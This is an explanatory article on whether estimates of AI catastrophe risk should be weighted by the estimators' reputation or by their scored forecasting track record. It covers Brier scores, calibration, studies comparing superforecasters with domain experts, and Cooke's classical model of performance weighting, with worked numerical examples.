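# Reputation or track record: whose judgments about AI risk should count

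## What does it mean to weight AI risk estimates by reputation or by track record?

Many researchers, company heads and practised forecasters have estimated the chance that artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe. The main surveys define an AI catastrophe as an event, caused by AI, that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. Other estimates refer to human extinction, a collapse of civilisation, or a loss of human control over society. The estimates differ widely, so a minister or regulator who has to act on them must first decide whose to use. One approach gives more weight to people with a strong reputation, and the other to people with a good track record.

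Estimates vary widely even among famous names. In September 2026, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* gathered several of them. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, has put the chance of doom at 99.99%. Elon Musk has put it at around 20%, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton at 10% to 20%, and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, at 10% to 25%. Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs, considers doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Hinton also told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is making a wild guess.

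Surveys of less famous people tend to produce lower estimates of AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the panel's estimates as 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100.

Some of this gap comes from wording. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reported that Amodei gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", a phrase that specifies no death toll or date. The institute's post restates this as a 25% chance of human extinction within a few decades, which is a much stronger claim. Estimates also depend on assumptions about the speed of AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Two people who agree about the dangers of a given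 system can therefore still give very different overall risk estimates.

But wording can't fully explain why the estimates differ. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in which 22 people who disagreed about AI worked through the same questions. The concerned participants, all experts in relevant fields, gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters (people with top scores in forecasting tournaments), gave 0.12%.

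Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, argued in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that policymakers can't avoid the choice by ignoring the numbers. He said that participants in congressional hearings and policy workshops already assume the risk is large enough to matter, but seldom state the probability they start from.

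### Reputation, track record and the overlap between them

Reputation comes from a person's credentials, position, fame or standing in a community, whether or not anyone has scored that person's forecasts. The Center for AI Safety relied on it when it published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It listed the signatories by title and post, with Hinton as an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto. The statement contains no probability, so nobody can score it. The United Nations' *Panel Members* page also presents the 40 people on the UN's scientific panel on AI by reputation. It describes one co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, as a Turing Award winner and the world's most cited computer scientist, and the other, the journalist Maria Ressa, as a Nobel Peace Prize laureate.

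Deference means adopting another person's estimate because of who they are, without checking their reasons. Reputation makes deference easy, since people can see a title at a glance instead of spending hours assessing an argument.

A track record is a person's past forecasts, recorded in advance and scored against what happened. The idea of comparing experts this way owes much to the psychologist Philip Tetlock. In the 1980s, he noticed that highly credentialed analysts disagreed about basic features of the cold war, and he began to collect predictions that could later be checked (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, note that experts can be identified from their résumés, whereas finding skilled forecasters requires measuring their accuracy.

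Most public statements about AI are too vague to score for accuracy. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, point out that "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 0.1 or as high as 0.9. A forecaster who is wrong can also say that the event almost happened, or that it will happen later. A usable track record needs precise questions, deadlines and numerical forecasts, and it grows only as questions are resolved, meaning their outcomes become known.

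In practice nearly everyone mixes reputation and track record. An organiser who reports the median of an expert panel weights its members equally but gives everybody outside it a weight of zero, and the organiser usually chose the members by their jobs, degrees and publications. Forecasting tournaments also filter their entrants. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports that the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock helped to lead and which produced the first superforecasters, admitted only people with at least a bachelor's degree, and that almost two thirds of those who entered had some postgraduate training.

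A track record can also turn into a reputation. "Superforecaster" began as a label for people with good scores and has since become a credential. Popular Science's *How a US intelligence program created a team of ‘Superforecasters’* describes a company, Good Judgment, that sells access to its officially endorsed Superforecasters. A client who accepts their forecast because of the label, without looking at their scores or reasons, is deferring to reputation.

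### How to score a forecaster

The usual measure is the Brier score. For each question, take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't, and square the result. Then average over all the questions:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability for question $i$, $o_i$ is the outcome and $N$ is the number of questions. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 1, so lower is better. Here are two invented forecasters on three invented questions:

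| Question | Outcome | Cautious forecaster | Squared gap | Bold forecaster | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the bill pass this year? | Yes | 70% | 0.09 | 95% | 0.0025 |
| Will the minister resign by June? | No | 30% | 0.09 | 5% | 0.0025 |
| Will the company list its shares by December? | No | 20% | 0.04 | 90% | 0.81 |
| Brier score | | | 0.073 | | 0.272 |

The bold forecaster came closer on two of the three questions but still did far worse overall, because squaring the errors heavily penalizes a confident miss. Answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25, which is also better than the bold forecaster's score.

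Published scores come in two versions. Mellers and colleagues add the squared gaps for both possible outcomes, so a 90% forecast of something that happens scores $(0.9-1)^2 + (0.1-0)^2 = 0.02$ instead of 0.01. Their scores run from 0 to 2 and, for yes-or-no questions, are exactly double those from the formula above.

Calibration, one of the two abilities that go into a good score, is the match between stated probabilities and how often events happen. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated person gives 20%, about one in five happen. Mellers and colleagues checked calibration by sorting forecasts into narrow bands of probability and comparing each band with how often its events occurred. Their participants were well calibrated overall but did worst when they were completely certain. Forecasts of 100% made in the first fifth of the period a question was open were right only about 70% of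 the time.

Calibration alone isn't worth much. Suppose 20 of 100 events happen, and someone gives 20% to every one of them. That person has perfect calibration and has provided no help in telling the events apart. The missing ability is what forecasters call resolution, or discrimination: giving high probabilities to the events that happen and low ones to those that don't. The Brier score splits into exactly these parts:

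$$\text{Brier score} = \text{calibration error} - \text{resolution} + \text{variability}$$

Variability depends only on how often the events happen, and equals $0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$ in this example. The person who says 20% every time has zero calibration error and zero resolution, and so scores 0.16. Suppose another person gives 80% to 20 of the events, of which 16 happen, and 5% to the other 80, of which 4 happen. This person also has zero calibration error, but a resolution of 0.09 lowers the score to 0.07.

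Raw scores on different sets of questions can't be compared directly, because they depend partly on how variable the outcomes are, which has nothing to do with skill. Rain is harder to forecast in Philadelphia than in Tucson, as Mellers and colleagues note, so a mediocre forecaster in Tucson may well score better than a skilled one in Philadelphia. They let people choose their own questions, so before averaging they compared each person's score with other people's scores on the same question.

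Luck is a further reason to judge forecasters on many questions. In September 2011 the tournament's organisers asked whether a lethal clash involving government forces would take place in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters began at about 20%, roughly the base rate for a four-month period, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams averaged 1.44 on the 0-to-2 scale, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. This one question doesn't show that the untrained people were better forecasters.

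### Why honesty pays under the Brier score

A scoring rule is useful only if people do best by reporting what they believe. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event has probability $q$ and reports $p$. With probability $q$ the event happens and the penalty is $(1-p)^2$; otherwise the penalty is $p^2$. The expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The forecaster can't change $q(1-q)$, and $(p-q)^2$ is smallest when $p$ equals $q$, so only the honest number gives the best expected score. Statisticians call a rule with this property "strictly proper", the term that *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) applies to the Brier score. Someone who believes 75% expects a score of 0.1875 by reporting 75%, and a worse score of 0.25 by exaggerating to 100% or hedging to 50%.

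The incentive to report honestly is much weaker for rare events. Someone who believes 3% and reports 0.38% worsens their expected Brier score by only 0.0007, about a ninetieth of the penalty for believing 75% and reporting 100%. Yet the difference between 3% and 0.38% is a large part of what people disagree about on AI risk. Company heads and professors who give their estimates in interviews are not scored at all, so they lose no accuracy points by inflating or softening a number.

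### How people become superforecasters

The name comes from a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored from 2011. Five university-based groups competed to give the most accurate probabilities for questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. The questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and none stayed open for much more than a year.

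Mellers and colleagues belonged to the Good Judgment Project, the group that won the tournament. After the first year, they put the 60 best performers, about 2% of the forecasters, into five teams of 12. Atanasov and Himmelstein recommend a similar method to anyone with the resources, starting with thousands of forecasters, asking at least 100 questions that resolve within six to nine months, and keeping the top 2%.

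The chosen 60 beat every other group by a wide margin in the second year. This is good evidence of skill, since they would have slid back toward the average if their first-year rankings had reflected luck. The size of the advantage is harder to determine, because the 60 now worked with one another, knew that they had a flattering title, and made 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't yet say how well superforecasters would have done without the title, or how well ordinary forecasters would have done with it.

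### How much the weights matter

Pooling estimates means combining several into one. Equal weighting gives each person or group the same weight, while performance weighting gives more weight to those who scored better on questions with known answers. The choice matters when groups disagree. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 survey, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 3% among subject experts (people with training or professional experience in the field) and 0.38% among superforecasters.

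| Weights | Average of the probabilities | Geometric mean of the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| 4 to 1 for the subject experts | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| 4 to 1 for the superforecasters | 0.9% | 0.6% |

A reader who gives AI credentials four times as much weight as tournament scores gets a risk estimate of 2.5%, and a reader who reverses those weights gets 0.9%. The estimates differ only because of the weights, since neither reader has learned anything new about AI.

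The right-hand column instead takes the geometric mean of the odds. A probability of 3% means odds of about 1 to 32, and 0.38% means about 1 to 262. The square root of 32 times 262 is about 92, so the average is odds of about 1 to 92, or 1.1%. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) interprets this method as averaging the experts' evidence, whereas the ordinary mean averages their probabilities.

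People who study pooling disagree about whether to use the ordinary mean or the geometric method. *Average probabilities, not log odds* supports the ordinary mean with a case in which one expert has the right answer, the others add nothing, and the reader can't tell who is who. If one expert says 1% and another says 10%, the reader should then say 5.5%, but the geometric method gives 3.2%. The essay also notes that when exactly one of three outcomes must occur, the geometric method can produce probabilities that add up to less than 100%. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) identifies cases in which the geometric method is exactly right, for instance when both reports repeat the same evidence. So the choice depends on why the two groups differ. A reader who thinks one group has got AI wrong, without knowing which, has reason to prefer the ordinary mean's 1.7% to the geometric method's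 1.1%.

The geometric method also gives extreme views great influence. Changing the superforecasters' estimate from 0.38% to one in a million lowers the equally weighted mean from 1.7% to 1.5%, but it lowers the geometric estimate from 1.1% to about 0.02%. Adding one very confident sceptic to a small panel can therefore change the geometric estimate more than any adjustment of the weights.

Surveys often report a median, which doesn't depend on how extreme the highest and lowest estimates are. But when a panel is split into camps, the median can change sharply with its membership. Suppose a panel of 101 people consists of subject experts, who all say 3%, and superforecasters, who all say 0.38%. With 51 subject experts the median is 3%, and with 50 it is 0.38%. Real panels are less sensitive because opinions vary within each camp, but whoever chooses the members still has a good deal of control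 over the result.

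## Do credentials, fame and peer standing predict accuracy?

Choosing a panel by jobs, degrees and publications works only if well-regarded people also give more accurate answers. Burgman, McBride and colleagues tested this in *Expert Status and Performance* (2011) with 123 specialists in fields such as public health, ecology and biosecurity (the control of pests and diseases).

### Peer standing in six workshops

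The specialists met in six workshops in Australia and New Zealand in 2010. They ranged from near-novices to people with decades of experience and more than 200 publications. After each person briefly summarized their training and career, everyone privately rated themselves and all the others from 0 to 10 on how well they would do in the coming test. Burgman and colleagues measured each person's status by their average rating from the others.

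The test had 5 to 10 factual questions from the group's own field, with answers from sources such as unpublished experiments and regulators' databases. Participants answered privately, saw everyone's estimates, in most cases discussed them, and then answered again. Many of the answers were quantities, so the Brier score wouldn't have worked. Burgman and colleagues used an average error instead:

$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|\log_{10}\frac{x_i+1}{r_i+1}\right|$$

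Here $x_i$ is the true answer to question $i$ and $r_i$ is the person's estimate, both rescaled so that the lowest value in the group becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. A perfect score is 0, and the worst is about 0.3, for someone whose estimates are always at one end of the range when the truth is at the other. The rescaling stops one wild guess from dominating a person's average.

The table shows how closely status correlated with five other things. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. In the last two columns, a positive number means higher-rated people were more accurate. The original figures measure error, so they have the opposite sign.

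| Workshop | People | Experience | Publications | Qualifications | Accuracy before discussion | Accuracy after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity and quarantine | 21 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.39 | −0.12 |
| Animal and plant biosecurity | 24 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.06 | −0.22 | 0.01 |
| Frog ecology | 13 | 0.51 | −0.12 | 0.02 | −0.19 | 0.47 |
| Public health and medicine | 25 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
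| Risk analysis and biosecurity | 20 | 0.84 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Weed ecology | 20 (14 rated) | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

Status correlated with years of experience in every workshop. It correlated less consistently with publications and qualifications, partly because everyone in some groups had a relevant postgraduate degree. Participants' ratings of their own status also correlated with their colleagues' ratings of them, at 0.68 to 0.94, even in workshops where most participants were strangers who had heard only a one-minute introduction.

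Status was a much weaker guide to accuracy. None of the twelve correlations in the last two columns was statistically significant, and Burgman and colleagues concluded that the only way to find the accurate people is to test them.

That conclusion is slightly stronger than the data support. With 20 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to count as significant, so each workshop could detect only a strong relationship. After discussion, the higher-rated people did better in five of the six workshops, though only negligibly in one of them. Combining all six, with more weight for the bigger groups, gives a correlation of just under 0.2 in each round, with a plausible range from about 0 to 0.4. At 0.2, status explains about 4% of the variation in accuracy. The true link may be somewhat stronger, because scores on a test of 5 to 10 questions depend heavily on luck. Peer standing probably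 gives an organiser some information about accuracy, but far less than the participants expected.

Before discussion, the higher-rated frog specialists were slightly less accurate than the others, but afterwards they were clearly more accurate. Several of the most experienced people improved a great deal once the group had clarified what the questions meant and compared views. A knowledgeable person can easily give a bad answer to a question they have misread, and interviewers who ask scientists for the chance of "doom" seldom give them time to settle what the word covers.

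After discussion, a group's average answer matched or beat that of its best-regarded member in five of the six workshops. This comparison favors the averages, though, because it uses the best-regarded member's answers from before the discussion.

### The Great Barrier Reef and the replication of published findings

The workshops tested knowledge of existing facts. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) ran a similar test of predictions in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*. They asked 76 people to estimate future quantities, such as the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on one part of Australia's Great Barrier Reef, and could later score 13 of the 14 questions. Years of experience and self-rated expertise had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.17 at most, and none statistically significant). Accuracy also didn't clearly differ by whether people had a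 doctorate or professorship, worked for a university rather than the government, or had given expert advice on the reef before.

One credential, having published, did seem to matter. Participants gave a range for each quantity, which Hemming and colleagues adjusted so that it should contain the true value 80% of the time. The 54 people who had published at least one paper or technical report were better calibrated than the 22 who hadn't, by a median of 0.154, or about two questions in 13. Publishing more than once wasn't associated with any further improvement. Perhaps people have learned to work with measured data by the time they first publish, and later publications mostly reflect time in the job. But Hemming and colleagues compared people on many characteristics, so one difference of this size could be chance.

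The same project shows how peer recommendation can go wrong. Participants named people they regarded as experts on the reef, giving 85 nominations to men and 37 to women. Yet among the people who took the test, men were less accurate and more overconfident. Their 80% ranges contained the truth 61% of the time, compared with 81% for women, who gave somewhat wider ranges. Some of the most accurate and best-calibrated participants had no recommendations. The 13 recommended "experts" who took part may have done slightly better than the six recommended "novices", but the groups were too small to tell.

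Wintle, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, asked 25 people how likely each of 25 published findings from the social and behavioural sciences was to hold up when other researchers repeated the study. The group's average estimate was on the right side of 50% for 84% of the findings. But participants' backgrounds did little to predict who would be accurate, and people who rated themselves as experts on a particular finding were only slightly more accurate about it, if at all.

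Tested knowledge was more useful. Participants who did better on a 22-question quiz about statistics and research practice also made better forecasts after discussion, with a correlation of 0.46. Their Brier scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.24, and each extra correct answer went with a score about 0.006 lower. Most participants were graduate students or early-career psychologists and only one was a senior academic, so the study can't be used to compare professors with students. It does suggest that a short test of relevant skills can identify good forecasters better than a CV can.

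### Famous experts in politics and economics

Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) comes closer to the dispute over AI, because it covered politics and economics and looked at fame as well as credentials. *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019) describes 284 highly educated experts, with an average of more than 12 years in their specialties, who made 82,361 probability estimates over 20 years. Other accounts give about 28,000 predictions, probably from the same data, since each question had three possible outcomes and experts rated each one from 0 to 10. Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, gives the example of whether a government would lose ground, hold its position or strengthen it at the next election.

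*Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock 2011) reports that the average expert was only slightly more accurate than random guessing, and slightly less accurate than a simple rule that predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models beat everybody. According to LeCompte's review of *Expert Political Judgment*, specialists did about as well as educated professionals forecasting outside their own field, and both groups beat undergraduates. Some knowledge therefore helped, but Gardner and Tetlock found that the benefit stopped growing at roughly the level of an attentive reader of high-quality news.

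In a passage quoted in a Marquette Law School article, Tetlock wrote that it made "virtually no difference" to forecasters' accuracy whether they had doctorates, policy experience, access to classified information or many years in the field.

Style of thinking mattered more. The forecasters Tetlock called hedgehogs applied one big idea to many subjects and often called outcomes certain or impossible. Those he called foxes drew on many sources and hedged. As a group, hedgehogs did worse than random guessing, while foxes beat it and sometimes beat the simple rule too. LeCompte reports that hedgehogs did especially badly on long-range forecasts within their own specialty. When a forecast failed, hedgehogs changed their minds by 19% of the amount that probability theory required given their earlier statements, and foxes by 59%.

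In Tetlock's research, more famous experts tended to have worse judgment. In *The problem with punditry*, he wrote that his results favoured the sceptics, who suspect that the media reward something other than accuracy. Menand's *Everybody's an Expert* quotes his finding that "experts in demand" were more overconfident than their obscure colleagues. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that an expert who wants media attention shouldn't be diffident. This is probably because journalists prefer the clear, confident stories that hedgehogs tell.

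This finding applies only partly to famous people in AI. Geoffrey Hinton became well known for his research on neural networks, not because television producers selected him for bold predictions, so his fame is less of a warning sign than a pundit's. But reporters still choose which estimates to repeat, and an estimate of 99.99% makes a better headline than one of 2%. People who get AI risk estimates mainly from the news are therefore likely to see a sample that leans towards the extreme and the confident.

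The study has two weaknesses that may make experts look worse than they are. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledged that it wasn't designed to get the best out of people, since participants were anonymous and there was no contest with public winners and losers. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *Tackling Tetlock* that Tetlock deliberately asked hard and controversial questions and left out those that experts would have found too easy. Specialists may be far ahead of the public on the easy questions, so the results can't show that expertise is worthless. Caplan's objection matters less for AI catastrophe, where policymakers need answers to the disputed questions. It matters more for questions such as how a model is trained, which an AI researcher would be able to answer and a political scientist might not understand.

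### When credentials do track skill

Some professions deserve their reputation for good judgment. Gardner and Tetlock list weather forecasters and professional bridge players among the best-calibrated groups that researchers have studied. Burgman and colleagues cite evidence that judgment improves with experience in physics and weather forecasting.

Weather forecasters work under unusually good conditions for learning. Similar cases come up often, and it is clear who made each prediction. Results arrive within days, while forecasters still remember their reasoning. The atmosphere also behaves much the same from year to year, so the lessons stay useful. Bridge has the same features, with a new hand every few minutes and rules that don't change. Under these conditions, long experience usually means long practice with correction, and a senior title is a reasonable sign of skill.

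Seniority is a much weaker sign of accuracy when one of these conditions fails. Burgman and colleagues note that experts may do badly when feedback is weak or when they have to adapt to new situations. In 2011, Gardner and Tetlock put the limit of even a good weather forecaster's skill at about a week ahead. Political forecasters also have to account for people reacting to one another. An Egyptian deciding in 2011 whether to join a protest had to guess how many others would come, while those others were guessing too, so the past was a poor guide to what the crowd would do.

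Feedback can be added where it doesn't arise naturally. Tetlock and colleagues report that Good Judgment Project forecasters, who received regular scores on geopolitical questions, showed about as little overconfidence as weather forecasters. Much of the trouble with political experts may therefore be that nobody had been scoring them.

Forecasts of an AI catastrophe meet these conditions poorly. No such event has happened, so forecasters have no past cases to learn from. Most people who give an estimate for 2100 won't live to see whether the catastrophe occurs. The patterns may also be unstable, because the estimates concern systems more capable than today's and because companies and governments may change course in response to the warnings.

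Some parts of the problem offer much better conditions for learning to predict accurately. An engineer who trains AI models can predict the effect of a change, see the result soon afterwards and repeat this hundreds of times. A security tester quickly finds out whether an attack on a system works. Good standing among such people may well reflect skill at these tasks. But a catastrophe would also depend on how governments, armies and markets respond, and training models gives no practice at predicting that. An AI researcher's credentials therefore support the technical steps in an argument about risk more strongly than they support the final estimate of its probability.

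### Superforecasters against subject experts

If credentials are weak evidence of forecasting skill, we might expect people with good forecasting scores to beat the experts. The best-known claim is that superforecasters beat US intelligence analysts, who had classified information, by 30%. It goes back to a November 2013 Washington Post column by David Ignatius, who cited a participant in the forecasting project.

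Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin, who run the research consultancy Arb, reviewed the evidence in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022). They were confident that some people are much better forecasters than others. But they found surprisingly few studies comparing such people with experts, and they called the 30% claim a common misconception.

The study closest to the claim covered 139 questions from 2013 and 2014. Intelligence analysts forecast through an internal prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens and the price serves as the probability. The Good Judgment Project's best method was 34.7% more accurate than this market. But that method pooled superforecasters with ordinary forecasters, gave more weight to people with good past scores, and then pushed the combined probability closer to 0% or 100%. The researchers picked it as the best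 of about twenty methods after seeing the results, although several others came within 2% of it. Much of the gap may therefore reflect better pooling rather than better forecasters.

The difference is smaller in comparisons that treat the two sides alike. Leech and Yagudin found that a prediction market of the project's forecasters did about as well as the analysts' market. Their follow-up article for the think tank IFP, *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), put the fair difference at 10% in the forecasters' favour, but this wasn't statistically significant. The forecasters' simple average was notably worse than the analysts' result.

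Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, both of the company Good Judgment, replied that there was no direct comparison between superforecasters and the analysts' market, but they offered an indirect one. In the following year, a market of superforecasters did about as well as the pooling method that had beaten the analysts by 34.7%. This argument combines results from two years with different questions, and finding no difference between two methods doesn't prove they are equally good. Good Judgment also sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the answer.

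The analysts may not have been forecasting within their own fields. One commenter on Leech and Yagudin's review pointed out that the analysts could choose their own questions, so a specialist on the Horn of Africa might have been guessing the price of the rouble. If so, the study is weak evidence of how well specialists forecast in their own areas, whichever side one thinks won.

Infectious disease offers a better comparison. The forecasting company Hypermind compared the accuracy of experts, experienced forecasters, and people who were both, on 217 questions. Experienced forecasters were 3% better than the average expert, and experts with forecasting experience did best. The experts had volunteered, so they may have been better at forecasting than their colleagues, in which case forecasters' usual advantage over experts would be larger than 3%. Leech and Yagudin also report that users of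 Metaculus, a public forecasting site, forecast COVID-19 cases and deaths in the United States more accurately than a panel of experts did.

US intelligence agencies, however, anticipated Russia's invasion of Ukraine better than forecasters on Metaculus did. The agencies called the risk notable in early December 2021 and later very high. Metaculus users didn't put it above 50% until mid-February, and on 18 February they gave only a 15% chance that Russian troops would enter Kyiv. The agencies could draw on secret information, which skill at weighing public evidence can't fully replace. Staff at AI companies have a similar advantage when they work with models outsiders haven't seen, but they may also have reasons to keep quiet about what they know. Leech and Yagudin suggest that professional obligations and fear for their reputation can stop experts from giving their honest opinion, while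 outside forecasters can speak more freely.

Overall, Leech and Yagudin think the best forecasters have an advantage of perhaps 10% or more over typical experts with no training in probabilistic forecasting. They found too little data to say whether top forecasters beat top experts. Warren Hatch, of Good Judgment, objected that most of the studies in their review didn't include superforecasters, and argued for combining forecasters and experts instead of choosing between them.

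Forecasters have a practical advantage even if the best experts are more accurate. Their scores are public and easy to look up, while an expert's publications and job title are weak evidence of accuracy. A minister who can't tell which experts are best may end up choosing between an excellent forecaster and an average expert, and could reasonably prefer the forecaster. Testing the experts, as Burgman and colleagues recommended, would remove this advantage.

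Experts also provide more than forecasts. An engineer designing an earthquake-resistant building needs a geologist's explanation of how the ground moves, even if the geologist can't predict the next earthquake. Leech and Yagudin add that in very technical fields, people without deep training may not understand a question well enough to give a useful probability. They suspected that machine learning might be such a field, and thought there was about a 40% chance that it would be better to look beyond generalists to skilled machine learning researchers who enjoy forecasting. Tournaments on AI questions have since begun to test this.

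## How does weighting by past accuracy work, and does it improve forecasts?

After testing people's accuracy, an organiser has to turn their scores into weights. The best-known way of doing this for expert panels is the classical model, which Roger Cooke of Delft University of Technology began developing in the 1980s. Engineers and scientists have used it to estimate risks from nuclear accidents, volcanic eruptions, contaminated food and melting ice sheets. Forecasting tournaments use other methods. All of these methods need to produce better forecasts than simply giving everyone equal weight.

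### The classical model, step by step

The organiser asks each expert two sets of questions. Target questions are the ones a decision depends on, and nobody knows the answers yet. Seed questions come from the same field, and the organiser knows the answers, or soon will, but the experts don't. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, give an example of a seed question from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016 (the answer was 200).

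Seed questions should require the same kind of thinking as the target questions, because the method assumes that skill on one carries over to the other. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, warn that it may not, citing studies in which experts who were better at giving ranges for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how two quantities vary together.

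For every question, each expert gives three numbers, the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. The expert sees a 5% chance that the true answer is below the first, a 50% chance that it is below the second (the median) and a 95% chance that it is below the third. These numbers divide the possible answers into four bins. If the expert's probabilities are right, about 5% of the true answers will land in the lowest bin, 45% in each of the two middle bins and 5% in the highest.

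The calibration score measures how well the results fit that pattern. Let $M$ be the number of seed questions, $p_k$ the expected share of true answers in bin $k$, and $s_k$ the actual share. The organiser calculates

$$r = 2M\sum_{k=1}^{4}s_k\ln\frac{s_k}{p_k}, \qquad C = P(\chi^2_3 \ge r)$$

The statistic $r$ is 0 when the shares match exactly and grows as they diverge. $C$ is a p-value, the probability that an expert whose stated probabilities were right would show a mismatch at least this large by chance. The formula computes it from the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. A $C$ near 1 is excellent and a $C$ near 0 is very poor.

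Suppose an expert answers 20 seed questions, and the true answers fall 4, 6, 6 and 4 into the four bins, where the expert's own probabilities imply 1, 9, 9 and 1. The actual shares are 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, so

$$r = 40\left(0.4\ln 4 + 0.6\ln\tfrac{2}{3}\right) = 40\,(0.5545-0.2433) \approx 12.45$$

This gives a p-value of about 0.006. The expert was overconfident, since 8 of the 20 answers fell outside the expert's ranges when only 2 were expected to.

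Good calibration isn't enough, because an expert can achieve it with ranges so wide that they are useless. The information score therefore rewards narrow ranges. For one question it is

$$I = \sum_{k=1}^{4}p_k\ln\frac{p_k}{u_k}$$

Here $u_k$ is the fraction of the whole scale that bin $k$ covers. The scale usually runs from the lowest to the highest number that any expert gave, or to the true answer if that lies further out, plus 10% at each end. The expert's final score $I$ is the average over all questions. On a scale from 0 to 100, quantiles of 40, 50 and 60 score about 1.1, while quantiles of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55, so halving the width of the range roughly doubles the score in this example. The true answer has almost no effect on the score, so a narrow range gets a high score even when it is completely wrong.

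The organiser multiplies the two scores, gives zero to anyone whose calibration score is below a cut-off $\alpha$, and rescales the results so that the weights add up to 1:

$$w_i = \frac{C_i I_i\,\mathbf{1}[C_i\ge\alpha]}{\sum_j C_j I_j\,\mathbf{1}[C_j\ge\alpha]}$$

The bracketed term equals 1 if the expert passes the cut-off and 0 otherwise. Here is the overconfident expert on an invented panel with two others, using a cut-off of 0.01:

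| Expert | True answers in the four bins | Calibration score | Information score | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow ranges | 4, 6, 6, 4 | 0.006 | 2.0 | 0.012 | 0% |
| Medium ranges | 1, 12, 7, 0 | 0.34 | 1.5 | 0.50 | 45% |
| Wide ranges | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 0.62 | 1.0 | 0.62 | 55% |

The overconfident expert has the highest information score but gets no weight. Even without a cut-off, that expert would get only 1% of the weight, because calibration scores can differ by a factor of thousands, while information scores on a panel usually differ by less than a factor of three.

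Finally, the organiser uses these weights to average the experts' probabilities for the target questions. Averaging their quantiles is a common shortcut, but it can produce a range that every expert thinks is wrong. If one expert is 90% sure that a quantity lies between 0 and 1, and another is 90% sure that it lies between 10 and 11, averaging their quantiles with equal weights gives a range of 5 to 6, which both consider very unlikely. Averaging their probabilities spreads the pooled forecast across both original ranges.

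### Where to put the cut-off

Cooke's theory requires a cut-off so that experts get their best long-run score by stating what they believe, but it doesn't say how high the cut-off should be. Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, describes three choices. The organiser can use a fixed value such as 0.05 or 0.01, set it so low that everyone keeps some weight, or pick whichever value makes the pooled forecast score best on the seed questions. The last option typically gives weight to only one or two experts.

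When there are few seed questions, a couple of answers can change the calibration score a lot. If two more true answers had fallen inside the overconfident expert's ranges, giving bins of 3, 7, 7 and 3, the score would have risen from 0.006 to 0.10, enough to pass even the stricter cut-off of 0.05. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 seed questions for a workshop of a day or more, instead of the usual ten or so.

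Hanea and Nane also describe two invented experts who give the same ranges on ten questions and differ only in four of their medians. One expert's four medians are exactly right, but the model counts a true answer equal to the median as falling in the bin just below it, so this expert scores 0.39 while the other scores 0.83. Hanea and Nane conclude that nobody should read much into differences between scores above 0.05. The weighting formula still gives the less accurate expert about twice the weight.

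### Does the classical model beat equal weights?

Analysts can score a pooled forecast as if it came from a single expert, by multiplying its calibration and information scores. Performance weighting got a higher combined score than equal weighting in 53 of the 58 studies Cooke lists from 2006 to 2021. But this test favors performance weighting, because it uses the same seed questions to set the weights and to score the forecasts. A fair test has to use different questions for each.

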